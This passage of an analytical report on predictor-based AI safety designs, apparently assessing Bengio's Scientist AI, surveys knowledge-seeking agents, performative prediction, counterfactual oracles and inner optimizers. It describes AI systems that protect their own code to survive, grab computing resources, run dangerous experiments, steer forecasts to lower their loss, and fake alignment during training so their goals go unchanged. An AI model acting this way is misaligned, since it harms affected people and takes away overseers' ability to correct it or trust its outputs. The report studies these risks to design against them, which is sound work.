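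|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal | Sets its own reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that only tries to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Fakes the observations | Depends on the goal; may find somewhere safe first |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Acts much like a survival agent, but blind |
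| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it constantly | Protects its code and keeps investigating |

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each correct prediction. Although this score also sounds epistemic, the agent can earn a point every time by having the box output something trivial, after which it sees nothing of the world. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this trick, because observations it wrote itself give it no information about what lies behind the box.

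Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-seeking agent will start using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If the agent can otherwise expect half the maximum reward, the confidence it needs is at most 1/(2 − 0.5), or about 67%. After that, only a change to its code can lower its reward, so it behaves like a survival agent. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it must keep choosing actions intelligently to learn, but surviving isn't enough to raise its score.

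They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments are informal, and some cover only special cases, such as an environment that can replace the agent's program with only one very simple alternative. More seriously, they judge an agent by whether it does what its designer specified, and an agent can do that while causing great harm to anyone nearby.

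### The most informative test can be the worst one

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent controls an old dam above a town. It gives the dam a 50% chance of failing in a major flood, and it can run one test a day.

| Test | How often the result is right | Expected information gain | Risk to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound scan | 80% | 0.28 bits | None |
| Drilling out samples | 95% | 0.71 bits | None |
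| Filling the reservoir to flood level | 100% | 1 bit | 50% chance of destruction |

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A scan would leave it 80% sure, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty remaining, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. Filling the reservoir scores highest because it settles the question. Allowing more time doesn't help much, because two days of drilling would gain 0.88 bits on average, while filling the reservoir gains a full bit on the first day and leaves the second day free for another question.

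The designer could subtract a penalty of c bits for destroying the town. Filling the reservoir would then score 1 − 0.5c, and drilling would beat it if c were above 0.57. But if filling the reservoir also settled nine other equally uncertain questions, c would have to be above 18.6. The target would also no longer be purely epistemic, and the designer would need to set a penalty in bits for losing anything else worth keeping.

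Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Avoiding traps would not protect the town, because a flooded valley isn't a trap for an agent whose instruments survive. The agent might spare people because they are informative, but it could also experiment on them for the same reason.

The agent's score depends only on its beliefs, but the agent searches over actions and selects each one for the observations it will produce. If engineers locked the gates that hold back the water, the agent would look for another way to fill the reservoir. This makes it goal-directed, and its goal is a future state of the world in which the beliefs in its memory are less uncertain. Scoring a system only on its beliefs is therefore not enough for safety if the system improves its score by acting.

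### Resources for the sake of accuracy

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Nick Bostrom applied this to a purely intellectual goal in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, people ask an AI to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers. The AI turns the Solar System, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

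The same reasoning seems to apply to a system like Bengio's. Accuracy improves with more computing power, data and time, so a system whose goal is accuracy would try to get all three. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* itself raises the objection that Omohundro's argument also applies to a goal of accurate prediction.

The argument needs a further step, which is that something selects actions or answers for the accuracy they will produce later. Compare the two problems:

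an agent that seeks accuracy: choose an action a to maximize E[ later accuracy | a ]

training the Predictor: choose a network Q to minimize J(Q), with the dataset fixed

More computing power would help with the second problem too, since a larger network trained for longer should get closer to the posterior. But training only compares networks, and consequence-invariant training is meant to guarantee that no network gets a lower J because its answers led LawZero to buy more processors. If the Predictor were asked about the Riemann hypothesis, it would return a probability and stop, even if taking over a data centre would have allowed a better answer.

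J also doesn't reward the Predictor for becoming more certain. If the evidence in the dataset supports even odds that the dam would fail, a network that outputs 0.5 already matches the posterior on that question. Filling the reservoir would create new evidence, and so a new posterior, without bringing the network any closer to the old one. A fixed target therefore removes the knowledge-seeking agent's reason to experiment, but not its reason to acquire computing power, because extra computation brings an approximation closer to a fixed posterior. Bostrom's argument applies to any part of the system that can choose actions and earns its score by improving that approximation.

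### Choosing which calculation to run

A system with limited time can't run every calculation that might improve its answer. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated choosing which calculations to run as a decision problem. They described a calculation as an action inside the computer, whose value comes from its chance of changing what the system does next, minus the loss caused by the delay.

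Suppose a program has to recommend one of two drugs, which it values at 10 and 9. A minute's calculation about the second drug has a 25% chance of raising its value to 15 and a 75% chance of lowering it to 7. If the value rises, the program switches drugs and gains 5. If it falls, the program keeps its original choice and gains nothing. The calculation is therefore worth 1.25 on average. The program should run it if a minute's delay reduces the value of the recommendation by 0.5, but should answer immediately if the delay reduces it by 2. A calculation that could only move the second drug's value between 8.5 and 9.5 would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the recommendation.

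A predictor could choose calculations by how much they are likely to reduce its error. Some choice of this kind is hard to avoid in a capable system, so critics are right that good inference can involve selecting actions. The consequences depend on which actions the system can take. Choosing the next step of a calculation within a fixed allowance of processor time affects little outside the machine. If the system can also rent servers or run programs with internet access, the same rule for reducing error could lead it to acquire resources.

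Bengio's rule scores components that choose tool calls only on fit to the posterior, but this doesn't remove the danger. A component that could rent servers could still improve its score by renting them, so the Scaffold would also need to fix the budget and the list of permitted tools.

Document searches are harder to classify. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* permits tool use only when it reduces the approximation error on the current query. But adding a document to the query's condition changes the target from P(y | x) to P(y | x, document), so it isn't obvious how a search can count as reducing the error on the original query.

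### Would agents outcompete tools?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known case that tool AIs, which only compute answers for people to use, would become agents. His economic argument is that a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and costs more to run. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because an AI that has learned to choose actions can choose which examples to train on, which parts of an input to examine and how to design the next network, all of which also improve its predictions.

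Choosing one's own data can make a large difference. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. If it tests the middle dose and then keeps halving the remaining range, it needs at most ten tests. If it tests doses at random, it needs about 1,500 on average, because it has to test both the highest non-toxic dose and the lowest toxic one.

But a program can halve a range with a few lines of code and no preference about the result. Most of the choices Gwern lists also take place inside the computer, where a developer can reward them for accuracy on fixed data. His argument that tools will be less intelligent therefore supports building systems that choose among calculations and training examples, but it doesn't show that such systems must pursue outcomes in the world. His economic argument is harder to answer, because a company that lets an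 AI act without approval will be faster than one that doesn't, whatever inference method either uses.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a different objection, about discovery. He thinks that discovering something new requires deciding what to think about next. A mathematician tries a lemma, notices that it looks promising, follows it for a while and perhaps gives up. Byrnes argues that a machine would need something like reinforcement learning over its own thoughts to become good at making these choices. If the same learned process also evaluates plans for acting on people, a preference for solving the problem could influence those plans.

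Bengio's Explainer would be a partial answer if developers gave it a purely epistemic reward. A proof search can also look goal-directed while changing only a list of formulas. Whether a learned search would stay within those limits depends partly on whether training produces inner optimizers, which the reward alone doesn't determine.

Another objection is that learning about causes requires experiments. Suppose medical records show that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may lengthen life, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. If both explanations predict the same records, more records of the same kind won't change their relative odds. Assigning the vitamin by coin toss would distinguish between the explanations.

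So someone has to intervene, though not necessarily the predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include observations from medical studies and replicated experiments, and a randomized trial is just as informative when someone else has run it. This doesn't help with questions that nobody has tested.

AIXI sometimes explores too little and settles permanently for a mediocre strategy. Leike and Hutter describe an alternative, BayesExp, which pursues reward until the expected information gain passes a threshold and then explores for a while. Over time, the average gap between its performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero. But Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent that explores enough to guarantee it becomes optimal in every computable environment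 will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Such an agent is therefore an unrealistic competitor for a system like Bengio's.

### What the restrictions cost

Bengio's design leaves active work to the Scaffold and to people, which has drawbacks. Because its dataset is fixed, the Predictor has no information about later events unless someone puts them into a query or trains a new version. This could matter a great deal during an epidemic, when last week's figures may be the most useful evidence available, though it matters little for a question about chemistry.

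The Predictor's lack of memory between queries makes long projects awkward. If a proof takes several days, the Scaffold has to save the intermediate results and include them in each new query, and the Predictor uses extra computing power to process them again every time. Saving the results also restores some of the memory that the design removed, so the protection depends on what the Scaffold is allowed to save.

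Leaving experiments to people slows research. If a committee took a week to approve each toxicity test, the ten-test search would take ten weeks. The laboratory could instead test 31 doses at once, dividing the range into 32 parts, and then test up to 31 more within the right part. This would need only two approvals but up to 62 tests. The committee would also have to catch dangerous tests like the one at the dam. Filling the reservoir would top a list of experiments ranked by expected information gain, and a person would presumably cross it out. The committee might miss a less obvious danger, especially if it had come to trust the ranking.

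A search written in audited code is easier to inspect, but fixed rules may be poor at identifying promising ideas. If Byrnes is right about discovery, developers will want to train a network to guide the search, and will then have to control both what they reward the network for and what it can do.

There is little evidence about how large these drawbacks would be in practice. The toxicity example is close to a best case for choosing one's own data, because every test removes half of the possibilities. The experiments by Aslanides and colleagues used small mazes and agents that usually planned only six steps ahead. No complete Scientist AI exists to measure yet, since Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a version with tool use to later work.

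## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that never runs an experiment can still influence the world, because people read its answers and act on them. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. A system can therefore improve its accuracy by changing an event as well as by predicting it better, which gives Bengio's critics an argument that doesn't depend on tools or computing power.

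In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention traffic forecasts, which affect the routes drivers take, and predictions of crime, which affect where police patrol.

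### Stable forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability q for some event, and readers react so that

P(event, once q is published) = 0.2 + 0.6q

If the forecaster publishes 0.9, the event's probability becomes 0.74, and if it publishes 0.1, the probability becomes 0.26. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still right after people have read it, is 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model.

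Suppose someone scores the forecaster by log loss, which is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

| Published forecast | Probability of the event afterwards | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.685 |
| 0.165 | 0.30 | 0.665 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.729 |

A forecast of 0.165 is wrong by about 13 percentage points, but it scores better than the honest forecast of 0.5 because it makes the event easier to predict. Expected log loss is the event's entropy plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its real probability and the forecast. These two terms are 0.693 and zero for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.610 and 0.055 for a forecast of 0.165. The lower entropy therefore reduces the loss by more than the forecast's error adds to it.

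A forecast is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest loss after publication. This example has two such forecasts, 0.165 and 0.835, which score equally well. Publishing 0.835 raises the event's probability to 0.70. A small move in either direction from the honest forecast lowers the loss. With squared error, the best-scoring forecasts are 0 and 1, even though the event happens 20% of the time after a forecast of 0 and 80% of the time after a forecast of 1.

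A forecaster selected on its realized score is goal-directed in the sense used here. It publishes 0.165 because of how readers will react. If they reacted in the opposite way, making the probability 0.8 − 0.6q, it would publish 0.5, which would then give the lowest loss. Log loss becomes a world-state target when it depends on what happens after publication, even though it sounds like an epistemic one.

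The gap is smaller when forecasts have less influence. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises 0.2 points for every point added to the forecast, the stable forecast is 62.5%. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 66.7%, which makes the coin land heads 63.3% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, it curves upward everywhere) and neither the loss nor the data change too sharply as the model changes.

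Many machine learning researchers would prefer the optimal model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that directly minimize the loss after deployment. This is reasonable for a company that has to bear the loss, but it doesn't suit someone who wants an honest predictor, because the algorithms would efficiently find the 0.165.

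### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published probability of a run is below 50% and panic otherwise. The chance of a run is 5% if they stay calm and 95% if they panic. A published forecast of either 5% or 95% would then be correct. Honesty rules out every other number but doesn't determine which of these two to publish.

Accuracy doesn't determine the choice between the two forecasts either, because both have an expected log loss of 0.199. If panic instead led to a run 97% of the time, the second self-consistent forecast would be 97%, with an expected loss of 0.135. A forecaster selected on its score would then publish 97% and bring about the run, because panic is slightly more predictable than calm. A calibration check wouldn't reveal this, because banks given a 97% chance of a run would suffer one 97% of the time.

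The forecaster could refuse to answer, but depositors might notice that too. The system's designer has to decide what it should do when several honest answers lead to different outcomes, and needs some standard other than honesty to make that decision.

### What a better scoring rule can fix

A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if an expert who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Log loss and squared error both qualify. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether any such rule still incentivizes honest reports when the report affects the event.

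None works in every case. They prove that for any strictly proper rule, there is a situation with a single self-consistent forecast in which another forecast scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the 0.2 + 0.6q example. They also prove that if the way people react is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is self-consistent.

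They also limit how large the error can be. If raising a forecast by one point changes the event's probability by at most L points, then under squared error the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is off by at most L/2. For example, if the event's probability is 0.7 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast, the honest forecast is 87.5%, but the best-scoring one is 100%, which makes the event 90% likely. L is 0.2 here, so the error of 10 points is the largest the bound allows.

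In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. These were simple linear reactions, so the figure is weak evidence of how far off a real forecaster would be.

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if we know an upper bound on the forecast's influence. But the rule must make accuracy exponentially more valuable at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A network trained this way might predict poorly at probabilities where accuracy earns little reward. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a minimum that grows with the forecast's influence.

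The special rule for yes-or-no events still leaves an incentive to steer the outcome. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest, so in the bank example it would favour one outcome, calm or panic, over the other.

Another approach is to make several predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies a decision-maker who chooses among options partly on the basis of predictions about what would happen under each. The competition is zero-sum, so one predictor can gain only what another loses. A predictor scored on how far it beats an equally informed rival gains nothing from an outcome that is easier for both to predict. The method would presumably stop working if the predictors could cooperate.

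### Whether training finds the incentive

All these results concern a forecaster that maximizes its score. A network trained by gradient descent may never compare the outcomes of publishing 0.165 and publishing 0.5, so the better score may not affect what it learns.

Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a company that trains a system only to reduce its prediction error. People there worry that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One answer is that training just pulls each prediction toward what happened and doesn't reward the system for making the world easier to predict. Demski then compares the system's internal parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by betting on an event and then causing it.

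Byrnes described a related route in the same year. A network that learns by filling in hidden parts of its data has no incentive to manipulate anyone as long as its guesses affect nothing. If people then use it interactively, and its model of the world comes to include the effects of its own output, it might start giving answers that help bring about what they predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training leads a learner to pursue such an incentive. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would pursue it given enough capacity and training.

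In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Zero is the best guess for both in the current round. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the other perfectly predictable on the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts the higher error now to lower its error later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

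| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues tested an agent set to value only its current reward. Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, so the agent was supposed to defect. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because that means it has learned to give up current reward for more reward later.

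They tried ordinary training and several variations, including population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

| Training set-up | Did it reveal the incentive? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Almost never, in either test |
| Population-based training | Often, in both tests, with large populations |
| An outer learning loop that maximizes total reward over recent rounds | Yes in the second test, but only when the total covered more than one round |
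| Q-learning, with no outer loop | In 10 of 30 runs of the second test |

Population-based training did not change the loss function or rewards. Each copy still learned only from its current results, but the selection process could keep copies whose earlier behaviour had made their later task easier.

Population-based training sometimes failed even when it compared copies after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit now. The same correlation between successive moves can mislead Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. If the agent usually repeats its last move, most of its experience of cooperating comes with a reward of 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes with −0.5. The 10 failures depended on an artificial starting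 point, without which the agents always learned to defect.

A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced failures to close to the level seen in ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 agents that the outer loop compared every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

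Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article were more likely to return. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner and changed the users more. Within a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training increased the change in users only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't help in this simulation.

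The programs in these experiments were tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma test had a single adjustable number. The researchers also built an opportunity to influence the data into every test. The results therefore can't show how often a large model would find such an opportunity in practice. But they show that a harmless loss function isn't enough, because an innocent-looking change in how developers choose between models can reveal the incentive to influence the data.

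### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to keep a forecast's influence from affecting its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions and gets a reward only when nobody reads the answer.

1. The oracle produces an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year.
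2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic process waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = S(F, o) if an erasure happens, and 0 otherwise

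where S is the scoring rule. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for an extreme case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would take any chance to escape.

They tested the reward on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the network's prediction was published, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. The self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5, but a counterfactual oracle isn't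 rewarded for giving it.

So the oracle avoids steering, but its forecasts sometimes become false because people read them. For warnings, this is often an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts they can then prove wrong. To decide whether to evacuate, a town can use a forecast of how many people will die in a flood if nobody reads the forecast.

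The method has practical limits. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored ones. An automatic process must also be able to check the result, so if doctors ask whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the doctors never see the answer. When an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

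*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People would never have to go without an answer, but the system's predictions about that world would have to be right without the direct check a real erasure provides.

### Treating a released answer as an intervention

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a Predictor that estimates its own influence as it would any other cause and effect, rather than ignoring it. The design treats a released answer as an intervention, an action that can change later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. In the first example, the Predictor would answer a separate question about how likely the event is for each number the Scaffold might release. If the Scaffold releases 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the correct answers are 0.26, 0.5 and 0.74 respectively.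 Each question has a single posterior probability, so the training target never has to be self-consistent.

The choice of what to publish comes later. The Scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(event | the Scaffold releases q)

In the first example it would find 0.5. In the bank example it would find both 5% and 95% and have to choose between them. The paper allows it to prefer the lower predicted probability of harm, which here is 5%.

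The Scaffold publishes 5% because doing so prevents a run, so it is still steering. Like the Guardrail, though, it follows a criterion that people chose and can inspect. Its power to steer depends on how many forecasts are self-consistent. In the random walk that Bengio and colleagues use as a test, every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is self-consistent, so the rule for choosing among them largely controls where the marker goes.

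During training, the network may practise on simulated futures that include its own released answers, but the design blocks any training signal from flowing back through those answers. In the first example, if the current forecast is 0.4, the event's probability is 0.44. When training treats the 0.44 as fixed, the slope of the log loss is −0.17, so gradient descent raises the forecast toward 0.44. When training also accounts for the forecast's effect on that probability, the slope is +0.08, so gradient descent lowers the forecast, away from the honest answer. Blocking the signal leaves the network and the loss function unchanged but removes the part of the slope that comes from influencing readers.

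Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training in general. A method that improves the forecast while holding the event's probability fixed, then repeats this with the new probability, leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the starting point and other accidents determine which one the method reaches, rather than a search for the best score. They also prove that a market's forecast ends up close to a self-consistent one if each trader has only a small influence on it. The traders in Demski's market comparison are more dangerous because they can also act on the event directly.

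Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose a crew will repair a levee only if the published probability of failure is at least 30%. The levee has a 50% chance of failing without repairs and a 2% chance with them. Any forecast below 30% is therefore too low, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that the Scaffold can then release the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent. Among whole percentages, that is 29%, which is 21 points too low, whereas 30% is 28 points too high. The crew would then not repair the levee, leaving it with a 50% chance of failing.

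The Guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, because the crew stays at home whether the Scaffold releases it or withholds it. A counterfactual oracle would publish 50%, and the crew would repair the levee. The forecast would then be far too high, but most people living behind the levee would prefer that outcome.

Bengio's design can avoid the problem if someone asks for the levee's risk of failure both with and without repairs. The Predictor could report a 50% chance without repairs and a 2% chance with them, and both numbers would remain correct after publication. A Scaffold that weighed predicted harm would also publish a number high enough that the crew would be sent out. But a Scaffold that valued only self-consistency would do worse than one that ignored self-consistency.

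### Retraining on data that earlier answers have shaped

Bengio and colleagues let developers add events that occur after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, so each new Predictor would learn from a world that earlier Predictors had influenced.

A simpler system forecasts whatever frequency occurred in the previous round. If it starts at 0.165 in the 0.2 + 0.6q example, its next forecasts are 0.30, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.46. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. Ordinary retraining therefore undoes the steering that selection on realized scores would produce. The system and its readers together tend toward 0.5 from any starting point, so they form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, although nothing selects 0.5 for its effects.

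Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. They prove that it converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, it may never converge. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when they expect a traffic jam, so that a forecast probability of q makes the actual chance of a jam 1 − q. A system that starts by forecasting 0.3 will forecast 0.7 next, then 0.3 again, and so on forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would match the resulting chance of a jam.

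Smaller adjustments can help the forecast settle. If the system moved only halfway toward the latest frequency, its forecast would go from 0.3 to 0.5 and stay there. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of retraining that slows the changes for this reason. It also warns that some methods may implicitly favour models that make the data less varied, which would bring back a little of the preference for a predictable world.

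Retraining can also settle on a bad outcome that nobody chose. Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother version of the bank example, with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. Over repeated rounds, a system that starts at 55% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% will drift up to 90%. A slightly pessimistic first model could therefore lead to repeated bank runs, even if every later model accurately fitted its data.

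Bengio's Predictor should do better than this simple system, because its dataset would record both what the Scaffold published and what happened next. From several rounds of the first example, it could learn that the probability is 0.2 + 0.6q, rather than estimating a frequency that changes with each new forecast. The Scaffold could then find the self-consistent forecast, 0.5, in one step. In the smoother bank example, the Scaffold could find all three self-consistent forecasts and choose 10%, whatever an earlier version had published.

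This only works if the data show how people react. If a Scaffold has always published 5% for a healthy bank, retraining on its records won't show what a forecast of 95% would do. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes earlier work that gets accurate conditional predictions by having the decision-maker choose at random, with some chance of taking every possible action. For a bank, that would mean occasionally publishing a forecast that starts a run. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, artificial situations in which forecasts influence events, and adding the results to the dataset. Only testing can show whether what the Predictor learns there carries over to frightened depositors.

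The greater risk comes from how developers compare successive versions. Suppose a company trains several Predictors a year under Bengio's rules, and their forecasts in the first example differ slightly by accident, with some at 0.5 and others at 0.45 or 0.55. If the company keeps the versions with the best record on real events, it will favour those further from 0.5. If it repeats this for long enough, with small random differences in every generation, the forecasts would move toward 0.165 or 0.835. This is population-based training over years instead of training steps, and it has this effect even if every individual training run is consequence-invariant.

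A company that sells forecasts will find this hard to avoid, since its customers look for a good record. It could borrow Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea and compare versions only on forecasts kept sealed until after the event. This would be safer than comparing them on published forecasts, but less safe than comparing them on the fixed dataset, because a version could still benefit if its published forecasts made the events in its sealed ones easier to predict.

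## Planners that arise inside a trained predictor

Developers can keep the effects of forecasts out of the training signal, but that signal only determines which networks score well, not how they compute their answers. A network might score well on an epistemic target by running an internal planner, and that planner could have a goal nobody chose.

### How an inner goal can differ from the training goal

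Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the standard account of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and Demski's essay on selection and control was a response to it. They count a system as an optimizer only if it runs an internal search with an explicit objective. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible networks. If the network it finds also runs such a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, which this report calls an inner optimizer.

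Developers write the training objective, but the inner objective is whatever happens to produce good scores on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

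A predictor could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose developers fit a network to a fixed record of past events. Its inner objective might be to match its forecasts to the evidence or to make forecasts and events agree. Nobody could distinguish these objectives during training, because the only way to make a forecast agree with a past event is to change the forecast. After deployment, a forecast can also change the event. In the earlier example, where publishing q makes an event's probability 0.2 + 0.6q, an inner optimizer that minimized log loss on real events would publish 0.165 instead of 0.5. The training target would still be epistemic, but the network would choose its answers for their effect on readers.

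Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about an inner optimizer whose goal is unrelated to the training objective. If it understood the training process, it might predict accurately for a while so that training would not change its goal. They called this deceptive alignment, and tests during training would show little sign of it. They also wrote that it was very poorly understood when training produces inner optimizers.

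### Why prediction might or might not produce a planner

Critics of predictor-based designs expect inner optimizers because a capable predictor keeps choosing which calculation to run next, and training has made these choices effective at reducing the loss. Once the network is capable enough to detect that its answers influence people, or that more computing power would improve those answers, the critics expect it to use influence or extra computing power to reduce the loss, as it uses every other available means.

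The argument's inference from choices inside the computer to choices about the world is too quick, because a network can learn when to stop calculating without acquiring a general preference for low loss. Training on fixed data also penalizes a planner that acts too early. Suppose a half-formed planner sometimes mistakes a training example for a real query and changes its answer to influence the reader. The loss on that example rises, no later benefit makes up for it, and gradient descent weakens whatever caused the change. To persist through training, the planner would need to recognize training reliably before it tried to influence anyone.

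The critics reply that a weak planner would have no better strategy than predicting accurately, so training would have nothing to penalize. By the time it had a better strategy, it might also be able to recognize when it was being trained. This could happen, but the same argument applies to a network that predicts accurately in training and then answers 0.5 to everything after deployment. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so the fit is no reason to expect the planner in particular. An argument for expecting one has to show that planning helps with prediction.

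Planning sometimes helps a network predict. For example, a network that can work out good chess moves can more easily predict a grandmaster's moves. Researchers have already found searches and plans inside trained networks, though these serve quite different purposes.

### Searches and plans found inside networks

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simplified layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its prompt. Networks they trained on small regression problems learned to do nearly the same thing. Suppose a prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and the network has to predict the output for 3. It can start with a slope of zero, measure the errors on the two examples, adjust the slope to 2 and answer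 6. It does this in a single pass, without changing its own parameters.

This learned optimizer searches over beliefs about a line, and its inner objective is to fit the examples in order to make predictions. Finding an optimizer inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network is pursuing a goal in the outside world.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They disrupted the network's activity at one square of the board at a time. Disrupting the square where the program should move on its following turn often worsened its choice of the current move. In positions with a single clear best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

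Leela's developers trained this network to match the moves that a tree search favoured in games the program played against itself. Formally, the network predicts a search's choices. But the search chose moves in order to win, so when the network plays, its look-ahead serves an outcome, though only one within the game.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes planning that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated internal features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it wrote the first word of the next line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

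The model chose earlier words so that they would lead to a particular last word, and it adjusted them when the researchers removed its first choice of last word. This is small-scale goal-directed behaviour, though the goal is a feature of the model's own text. Such planning would help a network predict what human poets write, since they also think about the rhyme in advance. But Anthropic had trained the model to be a useful assistant as well as to predict text, so the experiment can't show which kind of training produced the planning.

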